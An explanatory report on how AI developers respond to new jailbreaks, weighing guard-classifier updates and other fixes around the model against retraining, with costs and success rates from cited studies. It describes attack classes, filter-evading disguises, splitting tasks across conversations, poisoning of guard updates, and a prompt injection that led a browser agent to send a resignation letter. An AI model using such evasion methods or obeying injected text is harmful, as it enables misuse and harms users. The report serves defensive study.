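# The economics of patching deployed AI models against new jailbreaks

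## What can a developer do when a new jailbreak is found?

Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, let the public use large AI systems but try to block certain uses, such as getting help with weapons or breaking into computers. They combine several safeguards by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use after release. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report, describes this layered approach as increasingly common across the industry. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

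A developer can respond to a new jailbreak in two broad ways. The first is an inference-time mitigation, which changes the instructions, filters, routing or account rules around the model. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The second is retraining, which does change the weights, either through a short fine-tuning run on extra examples or in the next full version of the model. An inference-time mitigation is usually faster, but whether it is also cheaper depends on the kind of jailbreak, how long it stays in circulation and how the fix affects other users.

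### Single prompts, attack classes and universal jailbreaks

The simplest jailbreak is a single prompt that draws out one forbidden answer. Once it works, people reword it. The versions that share its technique form an attack class, which one fix might stop altogether. In a post on the second generation of its filters, Anthropic names two such classes, reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks. A developer that blocks only the exact wording of a prompt leaves the rest of the class working. The residual success rate is the share of previously working variants that still work after a fix. If 100 variants worked before the fix and eight still work after it, the rate is 8%.

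A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviours. The term describes how much an attack unlocks, whereas an attack class groups attacks by how they work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), written about the company's most capable generally available model at the time, distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two kinds with less reach. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, while a minor one unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but that the filters block as a precaution. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* contrasts a one-off toxic remark with a recipe that repeatedly yields accurate, harmful information.

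Developers worry most about jailbreaks that attackers can reuse. In its system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one gets worse results at a fast-rising cost. The argument is sound for long projects, but it does not cover cases where a single answer is dangerous enough. Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity allows for such cases. It lets staff raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique if, for example, the technique has exposed a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

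### Why no deployed model is fully robust

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and OpenAI, in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model built by deep learning. This is partly because data shapes these models, rather than a programmer's logic. An engineer who learns of a bug in ordinary software can usually find and correct the faulty lines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that flaws in a machine-learning model are often harder to pin down, though they can be easy to exploit. Users can also type anything, and no test covers more than a small fraction of the possible inputs.

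It is also difficult to decide what to block, because much dangerous knowledge has legitimate uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives an example of beneficial research that looks harmful. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. A filter strict enough to stop every harmful request would also block a good deal of medical research, and attackers know how to disguise their requests as ordinary research.

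Davies, whose team has worked on safeguards with most of the leading developers, reports that the team jailbroke every frontier model it tested, though doing so is getting harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

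Models nevertheless differ greatly in how much they cost to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The estimates differ by more than a hundredfold, and FAR.AI reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, below an estimated $14,000. This is consistent with the institute's result, because OpenAI had given the institute's testers a live view of how its filters labelled each attempt, which ordinary attackers lack. Robustness is therefore better understood as the cost of a jailbreak than as a yes or no. That cost can rise from one model to the next. When four private firms tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, although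 OpenAI's own searches found new ones to fix.

### The timeline of a jailbreak

An imaginary case, with invented dates, shows what a developer is racing against.

| Day | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hobbyist discovers a technique that gets a deployed model to help with cyberattacks, and keeps it private | Found |
| 4 | She posts it in a chat group, where one member is a criminal | Available |
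| 6 | The criminal uses it | First misused |
| 10 | Another member of the group tells the developer | Reported |
| 12 | The developer's staff reproduce the attack | Confirmed |
| 17 | The developer ships a filter that blocks it | Mitigated |
| 120 | A new version of the model refuses such requests without the filter's help | Fixed in the model |

The exposure window is the time during which an attack works and is available to someone who would misuse it. Here it lasts 13 days, from day 4 to day 17. The first four days do not count because only the hobbyist had the technique. The disclosure-to-patch interval is the time between the developer learning of a flaw and shipping a fix. Here it lasts seven days, from day 10 to day 17. If only the repair in the model counts as a fix, the interval is 110 days, so a figure for patching speed means little unless the reader knows which kind of fix it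 measures.

The two measures can differ widely. A developer may ship a fix within a day of hearing about an attack that criminals had been using for months. Or a researcher may report a technique in confidence and wait three months for a fix, with no exposure unless someone else discovers the same technique. The window also does not always close fully on the day of the fix. If the day 17 filter leaves a residual success rate of 5%, an attacker who tries twenty random variants can still expect one to work.

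Any of these stages can stall, and reporting often does. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic provide any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak, with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, to the company now called SpaceXAI and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave work in the field and are campaigning for better channels, but the lack of them is easy to check. A developer may also detect an attack without an outside report. For example, OpenAI's monitoring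 systems can escalate accounts that cross set risk thresholds for closer review.

Developers confirm a reported jailbreak as a separate step because such claims are sometimes wrong or disputed. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said the jailbreak was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. OpenAI says it reproduces a reported jailbreak, mitigates it and then tests again. Even a confirmed jailbreak may have no quick fix. Anthropic's draft scale lets staff raise the severity of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch.

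### The possible responses

The table lists responses roughly from fastest to slowest, with two exceptions. Fallback is quick once a developer has built the routing for it. Withdrawal is last because it is the most drastic step, but it can take effect immediately, as when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in June 2026.

| Response | What the developer changes | Main model's weights | Who notices |
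|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans and restrictions | The access of accounts that show signs of misuse | Unchanged | The account holders, some of them honest |
| Changed instructions | The standing text that tells the model how to behave | Unchanged | Often nobody, or users who find the model more cautious |
| Blocking rule | A filter for requests that match a known pattern | Unchanged | Attackers, and users whose harmless requests fit the pattern |
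| Retrained guard classifier | The weights of a smaller system that screens requests and answers | Unchanged | Users whose requests the new guard blocks, rightly or wrongly |
| Fallback to a weaker model | The routing of blocked requests | Unchanged | Users on sensitive topics, who get a less capable answer |
| Fine-tuning the main model | The model's weights, through a short training run | Changed | Possibly any user, since other behaviour may shift |
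| New model version | The model as a whole, and often the guards fitted to it | Replaced | All users, and businesses with products built on the old version |
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the model | Unchanged | Everybody |

OpenAI may respond to an account's misuse by adding monitoring, applying stricter blocking, restricting access to biological or cyber capabilities, or suspending or banning the account. A business that passes on requests from many customers can label each customer's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one customer without affecting the rest. OpenAI calls action against accounts "a coarse tool", and it leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else. A developer can also add a rule that blocks the attack itself. This is similar to a virtual patch in software engineering, a rule in front of a program that blocks attacks on a flaw without fixing it.

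Some quick responses depend on slow work done earlier. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. Switching it on takes only a configuration change, much like changing the model's instructions, but OpenAI had to train the stricter behaviour into the weights before release.

The word "training" can also refer to the guard classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's revision of Fable 5's biology guard in August 2026 shows what retraining one involves. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules that define allowed and blocked content, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous material. Anthropic wanted the guard to block fewer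 harmless questions. When the guard fires, the system falls back to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, and in the company's tests these fallbacks on biology dropped by about 85%. A developer can use the same procedure to block a new attack.

All of that work went into the guard. Fable 5 itself did not change, so a request that got past the new guard would meet the same trained refusals as before. Retraining the main model changes those refusals, but it also alters weights used for every other task, so the developer has far more to retest. For this reason, retraining a guard classifier counts as an inference-time mitigation, however much training it takes. Without this distinction, a guard retrained in a few weeks would look like evidence that retraining the main model is quick.

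The two kinds of work overlap in some newer guards, which read the main model's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. These guards don't change the model's weights but depend on them. OpenAI trains and tunes its version separately for each model, so a new model version adds the cost of new guards. In the biological domain, OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the same jailbreak is less likely to defeat both.

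### The costs to weigh

Every response to a new jailbreak is meant to reduce misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian criminals have used jailbreaks in cyberattacks. The damage grows with the exposure window and the number of people who use the attack, and also depends on what the jailbroken model adds to the tools they already have. If it adds nothing, Anthropic's draft scale places the jailbreak in the lowest category without further scoring.

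The drawback is false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or downgrades. Anthropic accepts some of them on purpose, setting its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. When it launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions. Even low false-positive rates affect many requests when a model is widely used. Anthropic's first generation of guards caused refusals of an additional 0.38% of harmless queries, or 3,800 in every million. The second generation refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of live use, or 500 in every million.

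Guards also use computing power on every request. The first generation added 23.7% to computing costs and the second about 1%, so the cost depends heavily on the guard's design. Searching for jailbreaks is expensive too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. People also have to do much of the work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme around the clock, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

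The last problem, and the hardest to foresee, is that a change that removes one weakness may come with others. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI compared two versions of Grok, SpaceXAI's model. Expert-guided searches found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains tested. The comparison doesn't show whether the biology fix caused the other results, because the two versions differ in many ways. OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks against each new model to check that old weaknesses stay fixed, and it found no material regressions in GPT-6 Astra. Finding unknown jailbreaks requires a new search for each model.

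## How well do fast fixes around the model work?

Most of the published evidence on fast fixes is about retraining the guard classifier. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed making this the standard answer to new jailbreaks, because attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest defences of the time within hours of their release. In this approach, which the team calls rapid response, a developer watches for new jailbreaks and blocks each attack class after seeing only a few examples, instead of trying to build a guard that nobody can beat.

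### From one example to a new guard

The procedure has four steps.

1. The developer obtains at least one working example of the new jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind the example and writes new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. The developer trains the guard on the example and its variants, together with an equal number of harmless prompts.
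4. The developer resets the guard's threshold. A guard gives each prompt a score and blocks those above a set value. After training, the developer moves that value until the guard refuses the same share of harmless prompts as before.

Without the last step, a guard could appear to improve simply by blocking more of everything.

To test the procedure, the team ran six attack strategies from earlier research, including Crescendo, Skeleton Key and many-shot jailbreaking, against OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 and Mistral. Llama Guard 2, an open guard classifier from Meta, screened the prompts. The team also kept a modified version of each strategy out of the guard's training data, to imitate an attacker who changes a jailbreak after a developer blocks it.

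After retraining on one example of each strategy, the guard cut the success rate of the known attacks by 99.6% on average and that of the unseen variants by 93.6%. Of every 1,000 attempts that would have worked before the update, about four still work if the attacker uses the known form, and about 64 if the attacker modifies it. That is a serious obstacle for someone typing prompts by hand, but less of one for someone who can automate hundreds of attempts, unless the developer also acts against accounts that keep triggering the guard.

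Retraining the guard was one of five methods in the comparison.

| Method | What it does with the new examples | Known attacks | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the guard on them | More than 15-fold cut from one example | Best of the five |
| Pattern rules | Turns each into a text pattern and blocks prompts that match | More than 15-fold cut from one example | Clearly weaker than on known attacks |
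| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts | Smaller cut | Clearly weaker than on known attacks |
| Few-shot guard | Gives the guard the five most similar examples with each new prompt | Smaller cut | Closer to its result on known attacks |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt | Smaller cut | Sometimes better than on known attacks |

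The pattern rules did well on known attacks because a language model wrote a regular expression, a search pattern for text, for every example and every generated variant. It had up to five tries to find one that matched the attack without matching any harmless prompt in a test set. Prompts that share a strategy often share phrases and layout too, so a pattern written for one tends to match the next. But the rules match only characters, and some of the unseen variants used translation, misspelling or a different encoding, which change the characters and leave the request the same. A retrained guard can learn features that survive such changes. Pattern rules remain useful for blocking a widely copied prompt while the developer retrains the guard.

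The generated variants accounted for much of the guard's improvement. When Peng and colleagues trained it on the single example repeated many times, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over known and unseen forms. With 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. The same increase roughly halved the success rate against pattern rules and the embedding classifier, but changed it little against the defence prompt. A more capable generating model also helped the retrained guard, though less consistently. Developers can therefore get much of the protection by using more computing time, which is easier to find at short notice than expert staff.

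All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts, with guard fine-tuning causing the smallest increase. That result may make guard fine-tuning look better than it is, because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. The team thinks the guard did well partly because it was fitted to that collection. The attacks also all came from existing tools, and none were designed to beat the updated guard.

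### Rapid response at Anthropic

Anthropic has since adopted the method and tested it on prompts by human attackers. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers safeguards for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier exercise in which outsiders tried to jailbreak a guarded model, and split them by date. It generated variants of the attacks in the earlier half, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

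This test is more realistic than the original benchmark because the later prompts include ideas the participants had as the exercise went on. But they wrote those prompts to beat the old classifier, so the 0.53% doesn't measure how well the new one would work once attackers began to probe it.

According to the report, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create the new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, but putting it into production could take days more. Anthropic's response plan allows one to ten days for adjusting classifiers, and weeks to months for attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness and require a new kind of defence. Testing and release take up most of the time between disclosure and patch, so faster training would barely shorten it.

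The update caused more legitimate questions to be blocked. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believes that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce this increase. A developer that ships many such updates has to track the cumulative increase.

In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that with these measures in place, highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days, or 36 to 73 days a year. It could accept this because it assumed that building a weapon takes dozens of questions over weeks or months, so an attacker would keep losing access. The forecast depends on Anthropic finding out about each jailbreak soon after it becomes public.

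### A guard that updates in live use

The most detailed account of repeated updates is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen that sells a guard to banks and other businesses. It describes a system that has handled most of the guard's updates since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then spend five hours writing about 4,000 training samples and three hours checking them. Training takes another six hours on eight graphics chips. The whole round takes about 16 hours, or 24 when the new guard needs a further correction stage. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for the same job.

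Training Sangfor's guard took 48 chip-hours, compared with the 700,000 that OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The guard is very small, with 1.7 billion weights, and a larger one would take more compute to train. Even so, retraining a guard takes far less compute than finding the attacks to train it on.

In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that generate the examples handle poorly. Ming and colleagues describe six of the threats in detail. Only three were new jailbreak techniques. The other three were kinds of harmful content that the guard had never learned to block, such as help with gambling.

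Some updates reduced false positives. An update on role-play jailbreaks cut the share of harmless prompts that the guard blocked in the role-play test from about 67% to 1.7%, and the guard still caught nearly 98% of the harmful ones. The training data included harmless requests in the same style, so the guard learned not to block prompts for their style alone. This supports Anthropic's view that better harmless examples could offset the increase in false positives in its biology test.

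Sangfor also protects earlier fixes. Each round, it retrains the original base model on the data retained from every round so far, so it can discard a bad update without affecting later versions. A new version ships automatically only if its score on every earlier threat stays within five points of the previous version's.

Several of the paper's authors work for Sangfor and are assessing their own product. The guard handles only single requests or exchanges, not longer conversations. The 16 hours begin when staff start to confirm a threat, which may be long after someone first used it.

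Other designs try to shorten or remove the human step. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. In the paper's tests, the guard needed a median of two training steps to adapt to an unseen jailbreak. When Ming and colleagues ran it on their six threats, two looked so ordinary that the guard never started an update. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers, for example weekly or monthly, and adds what it finds to its store of known attacks. These searches can find only published attacks.

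### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from written rules about content, whereas rapid response starts from examples of an attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give a language model a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and have it write example requests and answers for each kind. They translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. To cover a new threat, staff can revise the rules and train again. Anthropic has used retraining of this kind to repair a classifier for Claude Fable 5.

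In the main test of a prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The practical version refused far less, but it was tested differently, on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. It reduced their success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

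Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers of defence on a sample of prompts from the human test. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Trained refusals lowered this to 14%, a classifier on requests to 2%, and a second classifier on answers to 0.5%. The two classifiers therefore accounted for most of the reduction against people who had put real effort into their attacks. However, the participants had been working against a system with trained refusals, so their prompts were already likely to get past them, and the results are a poor guide to how well refusals prevent casual misuse.

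A public test followed in February 2025. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for the first five days. On the last two days, four participants got past the classifiers on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. It gave participants automatic grading, which a real attacker would not have, and left the classifiers unchanged throughout. In live use, it could have retrained them as soon as it noticed the first success.

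The software developer Simon Willison objected to Anthropic's choice of goal in the first test, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The results support his concern. In nine of the 113 reports, the jailbreak got answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. In later research, Anthropic uses a lower threshold, counting an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions at that level of detail.

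The later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also explains a weakness in the first design. One filter read only the request and the other only the answer. If a user has the model answer in harmless-sounding code words, the answer looks innocent to a filter that can't see the request. More training examples help little, because the filter still lacks the information it needs. Anthropic had to change the design, and it published the new one a year after the first.

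The new "exchange classifier" reads each answer together with the request that led to it. On its own, it cost 50% more to run than the older pair of filters. The team then put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, a very cheap probe that reads the main model's internal activations screens the traffic instead and passes on about 5.5% of it.

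| System | Running cost (older filters = 100) | Live queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The fall in running cost is large and clear, but refusals improved by less than the 87% drop that Anthropic describes. The first generation's figure of 0.38% represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic says was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new system with their own version of the older one, and there the refusal rate falls by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

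Testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the newer systems against each other. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about two, so finding one is well within chance. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older system's rate. Reading both sides of the exchange therefore seems to help, although the systems protected different Claude models and the team changed the questions and rewards between tests. Red-teaming programmes also don't reach every kind of attacker. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

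Even successful attacks on the older filters made the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied the disguises used in two of these attacks to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32% with the other. A filter can therefore lower the value of the jailbreaks it fails to stop, though the gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

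### How quickly a guard goes out of date

A guard that works at release may not work for long. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

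They then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. The current version labeled the new prompts, and the team trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed from 4% to 0.3% over the whole period. Retraining on correct labels did no better.

Training a detector on its own judgements worked here, though it could easily have reinforced the detector's mistakes. The jailbreaks changed gradually, so last week's detector could still label most of this week's attacks correctly. The method also needs enough labelled data at the start. With one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector could no longer reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

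The data also made the task easier than it would be in practice. About 3,000 of the prompts came from only 76 jailbreaks on a sharing website, which the team sampled by popularity and combined with different harmful requests, so the same wording appeared many times. The team also assumed that attackers do not adapt to the detector. The detector caught only 10% of successful attacks from AutoDAN and 14% from GCG, two automated attack methods that were absent from its data.

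The result still shows why guards are well suited to frequent updates. Piet and colleagues point out that a leading model's trained refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks, while a developer can replace a small classifier every week. Weekly updates can keep up with people who reword and share known jailbreaks. They help much less against a new class of attack, because someone has to find it before the guard can be updated to catch it.

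### What fast fixes miss

Rapid response cannot begin until the developer notices the attack. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, the company looks for jailbreaks by running stronger classifiers over past conversations (where speed matters less), paying outsiders to report them, and hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets. When a prompt leads to a harmful answer, a monitor tested by Piet and colleagues applies the suspected jailbreak to ten other harmful requests and checks whether a model answers those too. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG ones, far more than the detector did. It also flagged 1% of harmless prompts, so the team suggests using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

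All these methods work best on attacks that many people use. For instance, Sangfor's automatic search for new kinds of harmful content alerts staff only after it finds at least 30 similar conversations. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly may never trigger such an alert, in which case the exposure window stays open no matter how quickly the developer can retrain.

Attackers also adapt to fixes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attacks tailored to 12 published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The 99.6% and 20-fold cuts therefore describe protection against people who reuse or lightly modify a known jailbreak, not how long the same guard would hold against someone who studies it. The four successful participants in Anthropic's public test needed at least 33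 hours each, while the company can build and evaluate a new classifier in under three hours. If each new jailbreak takes that long to find and the developer hears of it promptly, repeated updates can force attackers to spend much more time than the developer does. That advantage shrinks if attackers automate their search.

A filter can also judge only what it receives. The guard in the 2024 benchmark could read about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the system truncated longer prompts before passing them on. An exchange classifier reads both sides of a conversation but cannot connect it with other conversations in which the same person asks about other parts of a harmful project. Participants in Anthropic's first test tried dividing harmful tasks into innocent-looking pieces. To detect this across conversations, a developer has to monitor accounts over time.

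*Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that attackers can poison the update process, because they write the examples the guard learns from. Partly for this reason, Sangfor has a person confirm each threat and accepts the delay this causes.

With rapid response, some attacks will succeed before the fix arrives. Peng and colleagues consider it best suited to cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs a jailbroken model for a long time.

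## What does retraining the model add, and what does it cost?

Retraining the main model against a jailbreak strengthens the model's own refusals, which still apply when a request gets past every filter and require no extra computation per request. But the developer has to collect attacks, train on them without damaging the model's other behaviour, and replace a model that many people are using.

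### How developers train a jailbreak out

The developer first collects attacks and decides how the model should have responded to each, usually with a refusal or a harmless partial answer. It can then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. It can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both count as adversarial training, which is training on attacks designed to defeat the model.

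In research settings, a small amount of data can be enough to retrain a model against jailbreaks. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, retrained five open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained each model on about 100 harmful requests, both in plain wording and disguised by a jailbreak, plus 100 ordinary instructions to preserve its normal behaviour. One method trains the model to answer the disguised request as it would have answered the plain one. The other trains the model's internal activations just before it responds to be the same for both versions. Neither method needs people to write the correct answers.

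*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effort at OpenAI, which trained GPT-5 Mini, a small commercial model, to keep following higher-priority instructions when a user tries to override them. A second model, which had no safety guardrails, wrote an attack, tried it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, revised it and submitted its best attempt for training, so the attacks got harder as GPT-5 Mini improved. Short programs graded the answers, because a model trained on another model's judgements can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The team also included harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

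After training, the developer checks that the jailbreak no longer works and that retraining hasn't caused other problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process for ChatGPT updates. Staff run automated tests of ability, personality and safety, and experts spend time using the new model. OpenAI then gives it to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old version before releasing it to everyone.

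### Two retraining loops in use

The most detailed public accounts of retraining in live products are about prompt injection, in which an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker.

OpenAI's Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent, a model that can click, type and send messages for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker tries each injection in a simulator and uses the agent's reasoning and actions to improve it before settling on a final version. OpenAI has an advantage in finding attacks because real attackers can't see the agent's full reasoning. In one test, an injection made the agent send the chief executive a letter of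 resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

OpenAI trains its Atlas agent on the attacks that currently defeat it. In December 2025, the company announced that it had moved all Atlas users to a retrained model and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI calls this process a "rapid response loop" but gives no timings, costs or success rates.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about how Google DeepMind trained Gemini to resist these attacks. The team first generated varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools such as email, then used automated attackers to produce thousands of injections that worked. To get the right responses, they added a warning to the prompt, which is a faster fix than retraining, and kept the answers in which the model ignored the injection and did what the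 user had asked. They then used these answers to train the next version, Gemini 2.5.

A developer can apply the procedure to jailbreaks fairly directly, by searching for them automatically, training the model on those that work and then attacking the retrained model again. But the results for injections are a weaker guide to the results for jailbreaks. With an injection, the right behaviour is usually clear, because the model should ignore the hidden text and continue the user's task, whereas a model that becomes stricter about jailbreaks will also turn away some honest users with similar questions. The same amount of training may protect a model less well against jailbreaks than against injections, because jailbreaks are often easier to find. Shi and colleagues point out that their attackers need one specific action from the model, while a jailbreak can succeed with any of many harmful answers.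 Someone attempting a jailbreak also sees every reply and can try again.

### Where the time and money go

No leading developer appears to have published the price of a safety retraining run, but there are figures for parts of the work. Fine-tuning needs little computing power compared with building a model. In one experiment in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), adversarial training used 0.001% of the computing power of the models' original training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public data on such training and estimated that a model ten times larger needed about four times as much computing power to bring attack success below 10%. The computing power for the original training grows at least tenfold, so adversarial training becomes a smaller share of the total. However, these were fairly small models that sort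 text into categories, such as spam and not spam, and the ratio may differ for models that write answers.

Finding good attacks can take much more work. Shi and colleagues' automated methods needed between 540 and about 125,000 queries to Gemini 2.0 to produce their most effective injections, depending on the method and scenario.

Human testing adds wages and bounties. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini before retraining, after retraining, and after retraining with an added monitor. The testers made about 34,000 attempts. OpenAI set a bounty, usually $510, for each of 57 combinations of system and task type, so it would have paid about $29,000 if testers had succeeded on all of them. That is a modest sum for a large company, but it excludes base pay and covers one round of tests on a small model. The developer also has to pay to retest the model's other abilities.

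### How the two answers compare

*Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024) made an early direct comparison of fine-tuning and prompt screening as defenses against an attack that relies on very long prompts. Fine-tuning the model to refuse such prompts only meant that the attack needed a longer prompt to work. Screening and altering the prompt before it reached the model was much more effective, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) later found that fine-tuning and cleaning the input each gave some protection.

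Three later tests allow similar comparisons. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini with and without retraining, and with and without the warning in the prompt. Guo and colleagues compared GPT-5 Mini before and after retraining, then added a monitor that checked its answers. Anthropic tested several Claude models in its Chrome extension with no safeguards, with the original safeguards and with improved ones. The table shows how often attackers succeeded.

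| Test | Neither fix | Retrained or newer model only | Change around the model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking (Anthropic) | 61% | Worked with longer prompts | 2% | Not given |
| Injections in calendar events, Gemini (Shi and colleagues) | 100% | 94.6% | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Attempts to override instructions, GPT-5 Mini (Guo and colleagues) | 36.2% | 11.7% | Not tested | 7.1% |
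| Injections in the browser, Claude (Anthropic) | 13.8% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

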